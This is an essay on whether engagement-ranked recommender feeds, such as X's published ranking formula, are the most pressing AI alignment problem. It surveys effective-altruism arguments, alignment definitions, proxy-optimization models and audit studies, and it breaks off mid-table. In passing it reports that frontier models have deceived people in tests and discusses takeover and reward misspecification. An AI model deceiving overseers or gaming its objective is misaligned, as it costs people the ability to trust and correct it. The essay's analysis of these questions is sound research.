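# Are Today's Recommender Systems the Most Pressing Alignment Problem?

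## How feeds are ranked and why some say they should come first

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a user from a very large number and ranks them. The Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Instagram all depend on one. Search engines and shopping sites are similar, but their users start by typing what they want. Large platforms need some form of selection because they have far more content than anyone could view. In 2023, Twitter reported roughly 500 million new posts a day, and any one user could see only a handful of them.

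Most big social platforms choose what to show users by predicting engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Critics argue that recommender systems are therefore the first AI systems to go wrong at the scale of billions of people, because clicks and watch time are a poor measure of what people want. Some of these critics conclude that researchers and funders should fix feeds before turning to more advanced AI. This conclusion has several versions, all of which depend on how feeds are ranked.

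### From half a billion posts to one screen

Outsiders know more about "For You", the default feed on X (Twitter until 2023), than about any other feed. Under Elon Musk, the company released parts of the code in March 2023 and again in January and August 2026. Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) found a standard engagement-prediction system like those most major platforms use. X's feed can therefore serve as an example of these systems, though every company chooses its own settings.

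When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. In 2023 it collected about 1,500, half from accounts the user followed and half from elsewhere, according to Brigadir and Boykis's annotated guide, *Awesome Twitter Algo*. The current system uses the same two sources. In documentation X published in January 2026, a component named Thunder supplies posts from followed accounts, and one named Phoenix searches a global pool for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the August code, puts the combined total at a few thousand.

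Phoenix then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It does this with a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok model of Musk's company xAI. The model's input is the user's own history of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost it, copy the link, watch the video, follow the author, mute the author or report the post. It makes about sixty such estimates, a few of which are quantities instead of probabilities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. None is an estimate of whether the post is good, true or relevant.

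The system then combines the estimates into one number, the ranking score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the user takes action 1 (say, a like), w₁ is the weight on that action, and so on. Unwelcome actions such as reports carry negative weights. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights, so the weights are the most direct evidence available of what the company has designed its feed to optimize.

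The system orders the posts by score, with some adjustments. On X in August 2026, a second post by the same author kept 62.5% of its score and a third kept 43.75%, to stop one prolific account from filling the screen. Posts from accounts the user didn't follow kept 75%. The system also spread out similar posts. It selected 50 posts, ran a last check for rule-breaking and spam, and showed 35. A chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first, needs none of these steps, so many experiments on feeds use it as the comparison.

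After the posts appear, the platform logs what the user does with them, and engineers train later versions of the model on the log. Narayanan stresses that the model learns which posts to favour from these records of past engagement, not from a rule in the code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data. Users respond to what the feed shows them, and the feed adjusts to their responses. Nobody can determine the outcome of that loop from the code without experiments.

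### Two posts and one reader

The weights that Twitter published in 2023 are no longer in use, but they illustrate the arithmetic of ranking well. In the first version, which the company revised soon after release, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, a widely circulated figure that NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* repeated. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that the revised list gave 0.5 to a like, 1.0 to a retweet (now a repost) and 13.5 to a reply. The software vendor PostEverywhere has reproduced a fuller set from Twitter's documentation: 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for negative feedback such as "not interested", and −369 for a report.

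Suppose a reader might see either a friend's holiday photograph or a stranger's taunt about the reader's political party. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and the table includes only four actions.

| Predicted action | Weight (2023) | Photograph: probability | Photograph: contribution | Taunt: probability | Taunt: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
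| Repost | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.06 | 0.810 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.001 | −0.074 | 0.005 | −0.370 |
| **Score** | | | **0.191** | | **0.470** |

The taunt ranks above the photograph because its 6% chance of a reply outweighs its disadvantages. The reader is five times as likely to like the photograph, and five times as likely to give negative feedback on the taunt. The two posts would score equally only if the chance of negative feedback on the taunt rose to nearly 0.9%. The score counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one.

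These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of actions already taken. After the August 2026 release, people divided the weight on a report (−234) by the weight on a like (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that this is wrong because the formula contains no tally of likes or reports. Large weights also partly make up for rarity. If hardly anyone reports a post, the predicted probability of a report is tiny and would never affect the order without a large weight. Twitter's weight of 13.5 on replies therefore meant that one extra percentage point of predicted reply probability moved a post up as far as 27 extra points of predicted like probability, not that Twitter valued one reply as highly as 27 likes.

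The same two posts show how a single setting can change the ranking even when the reader and the posts stay the same. In August 2026 the weight on a like was still 0.5 and the weight on a reply was 5. If only those two actions counted, the photograph would score 0.15 and the taunt 0.32, or 0.24 after the discount for strangers, so the taunt would still rank first. But X had also added a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other, bringing it to 20. If the photograph qualifies, its score doubles to 0.30 and it ranks first.

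X made that change with posts like the taunt in mind. An August 2026 study of 715 American X users found that the For You feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with the values those users had reported. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* included a response from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of the same, and that the bonus for friends' posts had since cut such content by an order of magnitude. The reporter saw no sign of that improvement in their own feed. Bier called the bonus a "15x boost", but in the published code it adds 15 to a base of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

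### What the platforms disclose

X now publishes more about its ranking than any other large network, but the value of what it publishes has varied. The 2023 release lacked the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter could not share without exposing its users' private behaviour, and most of the code for detecting posts that break the rules. The company also had to publish the weights separately, because staff adjust them often and they are not stored in the code. Narayanan still thought the weights were the most important part of the release, and the first engagement formula that any major platform had made public.

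In January 2026, X released the code of its new Grok-based system, and Musk promised a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the material was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works, though the article acknowledged that no other major social network had released any of its recommendation code.

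The release of 13 August 2026 went much further. It included the working weights and the filters that decide whether a post may appear at all, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. The published code grew to between 10 and 15 times its earlier size, and outsiders can run some of the ranking components, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began to let frequent posters download a file showing whether its systems had labeled their account or posts. Several Slashdot readers made the fair objection, which applies to every figure above, that nobody outside the company can confirm that the live service runs the published code with the published settings.

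The figures also go out of date quickly. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October 2026 Musk announced two further changes, meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies. The public has mostly general descriptions of how the other large platforms rank content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service, and requires outside audits of the largest platforms, but it does not require them to publish weights. People who argue about how YouTube or TikTok ranks content are therefore reasoning from experiments, leaks and the platforms' resemblance to X.

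### Three versions of the claim

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues or brings about and what some person or group wants. People disagree about whose wants should count. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much alignment research focuses on future AGI because researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do catastrophic and permanent damage.

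The proposal to start with feeds developed around 2019 and 2020 within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Its members call a problem that competes for those resources a "cause area". Their discussion mixes three claims that differ greatly in strength.

The boldest claim is that recommender systems should come first. Lê Nguyên Hoang, later a co-founder of Tournesol, a non-profit that collects people's judgements of which YouTube videos deserve wider recommendation, argued in 2020 that short-term AI alignment is "today's greatest priority cause". Hoang meant aligning algorithms already in use, especially YouTube's, which by the figures Hoang cited accounted for 70% of a billion hours of viewing a day. Hoang argued that public health, animal welfare, charitable giving and clear thinking all depend on what people learn and pay attention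 to, which a few algorithms now influence more than any human editor does. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 although a vaccine exists. Hoang reasoned that if better information could have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, better recommendations on this subject alone would save thousands of lives. Hoang meant the argument to hold whether or not one worries about AGI, but also had a personal reason related to AGI. Work on today's systems seemed to Hoang the most effective way to improve the odds of aligning later ones, partly because scientists, engineers and politicians find present problems easier to take seriously.

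*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) makes the more modest claim that recommender systems are the best practice ground for aligning later systems. It calls the work "one of the best cause areas available to effective altruists", particularly for people with skills in computer science or product design. It describes an aligned recommender as one that serves what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. For example, a user might tell the system in plain words that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and it would adjust its suggestions to match. Or the system might show users once a month how their hours were divided between politics, sport and entertainment, and ask what division they would prefer.

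Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged the direct benefit to users, but their main argument was that the work would also help align AGI, since the two problems share technical parts, including resisting manipulation and learning values from language. Recommenders have billions of users and face constant attack from capable adversaries, so a bad idea would fail quickly and publicly, whereas it might survive for years in a laboratory. Early successes would then attract money and researchers. They also saw that the plan could backfire, because a public that had come to trust its well-behaved feeds might hand power to more capable systems on which the same methods no longer worked, and companies could use methods for reducing users' anger to increase it instead.

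The weakest claim is that recommender systems deserve more work than they get. Hoang complained that effective altruists show a certain contempt for short-term agendas, and Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on aligning recommenders rather than making them more engaging. When a critic questioned whether feeds do any harm, one of the two replied that several changes would be hugely positive even if feeds do none, including training on users' considered judgements after the fact and opening the systems to researchers. Someone can accept this claim and still think that frontier models should get most of the money.

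All three authors wrote before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, at a time when a feed was the most powerful AI system most people dealt with.

### What the claim has to get past

The comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay contain most of the important objections. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender said they did not know what "aligned" meant in this setting. The engineer argued that the system was already aligned in a basic sense, since people would surely prefer its suggestions to random ones, and that without a measure nobody could tell whether it was improving. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reviewed the essay's evidence of harm and found that almost none of it held up. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that this evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but maintaining that their main argument did not depend much on it.

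Shah also argued that, without a specific fault to correct, a change to a feed could as easily hurt as help. A system trained on too few considered judgements might strongly recommend something terrible that its training examples had never covered, and one that removes "mindless fun" might drive away the people who wanted it. Shah added that anyone mainly concerned about AGI should do whatever helps most with AGI, and did not expect that to be work on recommenders. Vendrov and Nixon themselves thought the most serious objection was that companies would align their recommenders anyway, once someone had shown that it was profitable.

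Out of these exchanges come five tests:

- whether engagement ranking is an alignment failure at all, and not just a product that some people dislike or a business doing what its owners intend;
- how much harm the ranking itself causes, apart from what people would do and feel with any other feed;
- whether anyone can repair it, in the sense that a different ranking leaves users better off and a platform would keep it;
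- whether methods and lessons from feeds carry over to frontier models;
- whether an additional researcher or dollar achieves more here than in work on frontier models, given who is already working on each and what would happen without them.

The three claims depend on different results. Feeds deserve more work if there is something worth improving, outsiders can help improve it, and companies will not soon do so unprompted. The practice-ground claim could hold even if feeds do little harm, as its proponents said, but it fails if the lessons do not transfer or if researchers can learn them faster by working directly on frontier models. Hoang's claim requires the most, because feeds would have to rank first among alignment problems, either because the direct harm and the missed good are very large or because repairing feeds does more for the safety of later AI than working on that AI does.

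## Whether engagement ranking counts as misaligned AI

Calling a feed aligned or misaligned requires saying with whom. The relevant parties are the company that runs the feed, the user at the moment of scrolling, the same user on reflection, and society at large. They can disagree about a single post. In the earlier example, a stranger's taunt outranked a friend's photograph because the reader was likely to reply to it. The company gets the reply it wanted, and in the moment the reader wants to answer back. That evening, the same reader may wish they had seen the photograph, and other people have one more political quarrel in their feeds.

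### Aligned with whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In two of their examples, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. In one example, Mark carries on regardless. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved its assigned goal but harmed other people. In the other, Mark is dismayed, and they class it as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The model does much the same thing in both examples, so the classification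 depends on how Mark feels about the result.

A real company's goals are harder to identify than Mark's. According to Social Media Today, Elon Musk wrote in January 2025 that X's goal was "to maximize unregretted user-seconds", and that too much negativity was adding to user time but not to unregretted time. By that standard, X's ranker was failing to meet its owner's goal. But a year earlier, Musk had celebrated a graph of total user-seconds, regretted or not, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion (Robison, 2024). Judged by Musk's stated goal, X's ranker shows a failure of direct alignment, but it shows none if the company's wishes are inferred from its ranking weights.

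Society's preferences are also hard to determine. The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under a few modest conditions, no method of combining individual preferences avoids this kind of problem except letting one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore count only the rankings on which people broadly agree, and a system violates social alignment if it contradicts one of them. Their test doesn't settle cases where people disagree. Few would defend a feed that recommends extreme dieting videos to a teenager at risk of an eating disorder. Political anger is a less clear case because some of it is warranted. Vendrov and Nixon feared, for example, that a partly aligned feed would dampen anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

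### One feed under three concepts

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts that researchers all call "AI alignment". The concepts differ in what must be aligned and in the standard it must meet.

| Concept | What has to be aligned | With what | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure locally | The developers' intentions | Passes, if they intend engagement |
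| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | Some outside moral or social standard | May fail, depending on the harm |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future AGI or superintelligence optimizes for | Targets that do not involve a takeover | Barely applies |

Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. A feed would be misaligned if it predicted users' reactions badly. Suppose the model gave the taunt a 2% chance of a reply when the true figure was 6%. With Twitter's 2023 weights, the taunt would then score about −0.07 and rank below the photograph. Correcting the error would put the taunt on top and, by this standard, improve the system's alignment.

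By the standard of social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable societal trends. Jha and colleagues give recommenders as an example of systems that may succeed at their task but fail this standard, by maximizing clicks while encouraging addiction or polarization. The definition doesn't settle whether feeds actually do this. It also only partly covers one of the critics' main complaints. Vendrov and Nixon wanted feeds to serve what users would want on reflection, but users' regret about time spent on a feed is a societal trend only if a great many people share it.

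Takeover avoidance counts a model as misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Read literally, the definition could cover a feed that pursues engagement at its users' expense. But the fear behind it is more specifically that a system more capable than people might have long-term goals that conflict with theirs, and might hide those goals until nobody could interfere. Nothing like this has come up with X's ranker. X's staff wrote the weights, and when they raised the weight on replies between friends, the order of posts changed accordingly.

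Takeover avoidance is also what researchers meant by "AI alignment" when they first used the phrase, around 2016, and others later widened its meaning. Some of the disagreement over feeds is therefore about what "alignment" means. But the harms people fear from feeds and from a takeover are similar, though a takeover has far higher stakes. Both would mostly be harms of misdirected competence, which Jha and colleagues distinguish from harms of incompetence, such as when a face-recognition system misidentifies darker-skinned people. If engagement ranking does harm, it does so mostly by doing its job well, and a more accurate model could make matters worse.

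### The objection that it works as intended

A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay dismissed the project as a political problem rather than a research problem, arguing that the algorithms "are already doing what the creators intended", namely maximizing engagement. On this view, the fault lies with the company, or with the laws and markets that reward it.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) accepts that feeds perform as designed but still calls them misaligned. Functional misalignment here means a systematic mismatch between what an algorithm optimizes (the accurate prediction of behaviour) and the human goals those predictions are meant to serve. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and so easier to predict, which means that a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about them.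 On this account, a company cannot fix the problem by collecting more data or building a better model, because both improve the prediction of the wrong thing. Publishing the code does not fix it either, because the system still maximizes engagement.

This reply is weakest in its claim about what the predictions are meant to serve. If a company means them to sell advertising, they serve their purpose and there is no mismatch. Lerman's argument works only for someone who already accepts that a feed should serve its users. There are decent reasons to accept that, including that X calls its feed "For You", but it is a premise about what platforms owe people. The commenter could agree with every mechanism Lerman describes and still call the fault political.

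The practical disagreement is over who can fix engagement ranking. Korinek and Balwit think failures of direct alignment mainly call for better engineering, while failures of social alignment call for laws, social norms and other forms of governance because they usually come from a conflict between the operator and everyone else. Four American states took the legal route, alleging in court that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children (Ruwitch 2026, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*).

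Vendrov put more faith in research. Vendrov wrote that most companies, if they had a robust, well-validated measure of how well they served users' values, would start optimizing for it even if that somewhat slowed short-term growth. As evidence, Vendrov cited Twitter's call for research on measuring the "health" of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. The later history of X points the other way. By Nikita Bier's account, the company knew about its problem with angry replies before it adjusted the weights, so a lack of knowledge had not held it back.

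### Users and platforms as principals and agents

Another commenter suspected that principal–agent problems were the biggest obstacle, and that the work was therefore harder than Vendrov and Nixon had suggested. These problems arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has different goals, and cannot easily check the agent's work.

The user of a feed leaves the choice of posts to the platform, and the platform leaves it to a ranking model. The platform can inspect the model, retrain it and change the weights, but the user can do none of this and has little idea what the feed left out. Technical alignment research mostly addresses whether a model does what its developer wants, and ranking models already do this fairly well. The critics' complaints are mostly about whether the platform serves the user.

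How a platform earns its money affects how far its goals differ from its users'. Ted Sanders, the Netflix engineer mentioned earlier who has since joined OpenAI, pointed out that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing. If people pay for what they want, Netflix should be aligned with what they want, except where they spend money on things they don't want. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* gives a reason to expect less alignment from subscriptions. Engagement serves a company's goals under any business model, because nobody uses a system that produces no engagement.

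Another approach is to give users their own agent. *AgentRecommender* (2026) builds on user-side recommenders, which people set up to correct what the platform delivers, for instance by balancing the political parties in a news feed. These recommenders can't use the platform's database or other users' logs. *AgentRecommender* uses AI agents so that it no longer depends on labels attached to each item.

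Delegating choices to an AI agent can also go wrong. According to *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026), a user who asks an agent to buy "a reliable laptop for work" may get the cheapest machine with decent reviews, because the agent optimized a proxy and missed what the user never mentioned. Platforms will also try to infer what the user is like from the agent's precise requests, to regain the information advantage they had over the user.

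### The engineer's request for a measure

Sanders's comparison of existing recommendations with random ones sets a very low bar. Almost any ranking that uses some information about a person will beat a random draw from millions of videos, even if it keeps that person up until three in the morning. One commenter doubted that feeds always clear even a low bar, and had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up more time than the commenter wanted to spend. The commenter proposed a different minimum, that a system is aligned if users are better off with it than without it. That test is better, but it requires knowing how people would fare without the system, and asking them whether they like it won't show that.

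Others suggested ways to create the measure Sanders found missing. Netflix could survey people on whether the service improves their lives and compare their answers with how much they let autoplay run. It could also give less weight to ratings made late in a viewing session and see whether users start to search more and watch less passively.

Sanders answered that what people say they want (their stated preferences) differs from what their behaviour suggests they want (their revealed preferences). People ask for uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows. Few rate anything, and customization tools often fail because no one uses them. Sanders thought that if Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, it would be unclear whether their true preference was not to subscribe.

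Nobody in the thread resolved this problem, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to fund the work, but it does not show that feeds are aligned. Researchers have since measured gaps between what engagement ranking promotes and what users say they value, though these measurements are useful only to the extent that we should trust what users say.

### Whether a feed plans

Rohin Shah objects that the core of alignment concerns AI that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations its makers had not seen before, "which is not the case with recommender systems". Shah therefore expected few lessons from feeds to carry over to AGI, but allowed that someone might want to work on feeds simply because of their huge scale.

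Vendrov called this the real crux, and replied that a small but growing share of recommenders learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error guided by a reward. If such a system is rewarded for what a user does over several weeks, it could learn to show something dull today because that leads to more viewing later. Vendrov held that these recommenders were "definitely capable" of generating and carrying out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. They also run in a changing world full of new situations, unlike the toy environments that alignment researchers mostly used at the time.

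Shah asked how Vendrov knew that. Shah thought most systems trained by reinforcement learning are better described as repeating what worked before, and that the only exceptions might be among the very largest, such as the game-playing systems AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Someone else argued that companies had an obvious incentive to train powerful systems to hold people's attention. Shah thought this was a reason to raise the hypothesis but not to believe it.

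Shah's argument is stronger. Vendrov offered no example of a recommender that had devised a novel plan, and X's published formula does not search for one, since it scores each post on one user's predicted response to it. Some newer designs optimize over a longer period. *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026) treats ranking as a sequential control problem, in which the platform accounts for what it has already shown and balances relevance, exposure for different items and fairness over time. But optimizing over a sequence is very different from plotting to evade control. Frontier models now make and carry out long plans, and some have deceived people in tests, so the contrast Shah drew is sharper than it was in 2021.

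A recommender system's effects still matter even if it has no plans of its own. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah separated intent alignment, which concerns what an AI is trying to do, from impact alignment, which concerns whether it did what we want. An AI that launches nuclear weapons because it sincerely believes pressing a button will bring happiness fails only on impact. A feed with no intentions can also fail on impact. Shah said that impact is clearly what people care about in the end, and that intent is a useful way to break the problem down.

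### Harm from simple systems

DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, makes a general argument for that last possibility. Companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to different users and keep whichever scores better on engagement or profit. The statistics are simple, but the results shape what millions of people see. DialecticEel approximates the size of a company's total effect on a person as

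size of effect ≈ average strength of influence × time of exposure

Neither factor depends directly on how clever the algorithm is. If a post could persuade everyone who read it to give all their money to one corporation, a very basic program that tried out posts and repeated the successful ones would find it and show it to everybody. No such post exists, as far as anyone knows, but a platform that rewards persuasive posts gives people a reason to try to write one.

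A commenter named Dagon objected that this only moves the complexity elsewhere, because finding or writing such a post would take a great deal of intelligence, perhaps again for each reader. DialecticEel replied that the last step, choosing what to show, can be simple and still determine the outcome. Both points hold for feeds, where millions of human creators supply the intelligence and the ranker selects from their work. A separate weakness of the formula is that it concerns only the size of an effect, not its direction, so long hours on a platform show that the platform's influence could be large, but not that it is bad.

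The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, shows a crude system going wrong in practice. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists on a site that ranked them by previous downloads, without personalization. Songs that got an early lead became more visible and drew further downloads. A few came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured in a control condition, was a poor guide to its popularity. The stakes were low, but ranking by download count was enough to make people's choices differ from what they would otherwise have judged good.

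### What each concept implies for the priority claim

If alignment means reliably doing an assigned task, feeds should not come first, because the remaining work is better prediction, which companies already pay for. When a ranker misses its owner's stated goal, as Musk said X's did, the owner has the means and a motive to correct it.

Hoang's version of the claim depends on the concept of social judiciousness. This concept makes the size of the harm the deciding factor, and it also affects who should do the work. If the main conflict is between platforms and the public, funding regulation, outside audits or user-side tools may achieve more than funding ranking research. A funder trying to support "alignment" could easily choose the wrong kind of work.

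For anyone worried mainly about takeover, today's feeds cannot be the most pressing alignment problem in their own right. They matter only indirectly, as a place to practise alignment or because they make society worse at handling more capable AI. Jha and colleagues warn that work serving one concept of alignment can set back another. A method that helps recommenders understand much better what people want might produce feeds that are better for people, but it would also be a step towards systems that are better at influencing them.

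## How far engagement departs from what users value

A feed ranked by engagement serves its users only as well as engagement reflects what they want. Two theoretical papers explain when engagement diverges from what users want, and audits of Twitter and X have since measured the gap.

### Optimizing a measure that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that pursues a goal covering only part of what people care about. In the model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The system is given a measure that includes only J of the L attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that measure.

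Their own example is a content recommender. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Diversity and well-being are harder to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize the other two. The table shows one invented path that obeys these rules. It starts from a chronological feed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume is high in diversity and well-being.

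| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measured value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization at first raises total value from 16 to 20, the most the limit allows, because the starting feed earned little and engaged hardly anyone. After that, each gain in the measure takes away more value than it adds, and total value ends up below 16. The designers get no warning because the measure they watch keeps rising.

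Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value, since any remaining diversity could still be given up for a little more revenue. Second, under certain conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute has diminishing returns, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The loss in the table is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. If well-being could keep falling, and its fall kept allowing more revenue, the loss would have no limit.

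Real feeds only partly meet these assumptions. The theorems assume a fixed measure and a system that optimizes it fully, but X's staff often change the weights. Diversity may also bring people back to a platform, so ranking for engagement may preserve some of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising the measure can guarantee improvement, as long as the measure always includes what people currently care about most, and the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to keep up. A platform can meet the first condition only if it knows what its users value.

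A measure can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. The main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward but must then wait a very long time before reaching it again. If the measure also gives a twentieth of that reward for an intermediate step, the agent scores best by staying at that step forever. Clicks are a plausible case, since people click to find something worth reading, but a system rewarded for clicks can earn that reward without giving them anything worth reading.

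### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still fails because it infers what people want from what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would not carry this risk. The argument weakens the objection that engagement ranking merely does what greedy companies intend, because a generous company could make the same mistake.

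The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post the reflective self still wants is worth v to it on average, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. With probability p, however, the post hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The averages for a session are:

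posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the reflective self wanted to view, and the second covers those viewed after it wanted to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
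| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the average session from 10 posts to 14, but one raises the user's benefit and the other nearly eliminates it. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which has happened. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions grow until the user suddenly quits. Engagement peaks just before that point, when the user's net benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users announce they are deleting their accounts.

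Moreish content can also be more enjoyable on reflection, in which case having some of it may leave users better off than having none. Engagement can also be misleading for reasons other than impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching when one short video would have been enough. Maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

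The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is reasonable, but the mathematics does not justify it, and someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is a fine use of time could reject it. The model also does not establish whether spending more time on any actual feed leaves users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms find out by surveying users and checking whether longer sessions go with greater satisfaction.

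Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the distinction with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of a set of articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained models to predict both answers. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants one article, chosen either by the models to match the participant's actual or ideal preferences, or at random.

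The main comparison covered 2,504 people whose actual and ideal preferences pointed to different articles. Of those offered the article they actually wanted, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the ideal one. The first group also enjoyed the reading more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the ideal article left people feeling better off (3.91 against 3.20) and more satisfied with how they spent their time (4.26 against 3.87), and they would pay about a fifth more for the service. Both kinds of recommendation beat random articles on every measure, so Ted Sanders was right that people prefer recommendations to random picks, but this holds whichever preference a system serves.

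This result comes from one article in a survey, which is very different from a daily feed. Still, people did like what they were drawn to, which is evidence against the view that engagement captures only compulsion.

### What Twitter's algorithm added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's own ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and judged how each tweet's author felt, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged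 its leaning and whether it attacked the other side. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 surveys.

This design separates the algorithm's choices from users' choices of whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that angry posts draw more engagement, but could not rule out that people simply follow angry accounts.

Milli and colleagues report effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome typically varies across people. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They also contained more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD) and made readers feel worse about their own political opponents (0.17 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier. The paper's supplement gives the percentages behind some of these effects.

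| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
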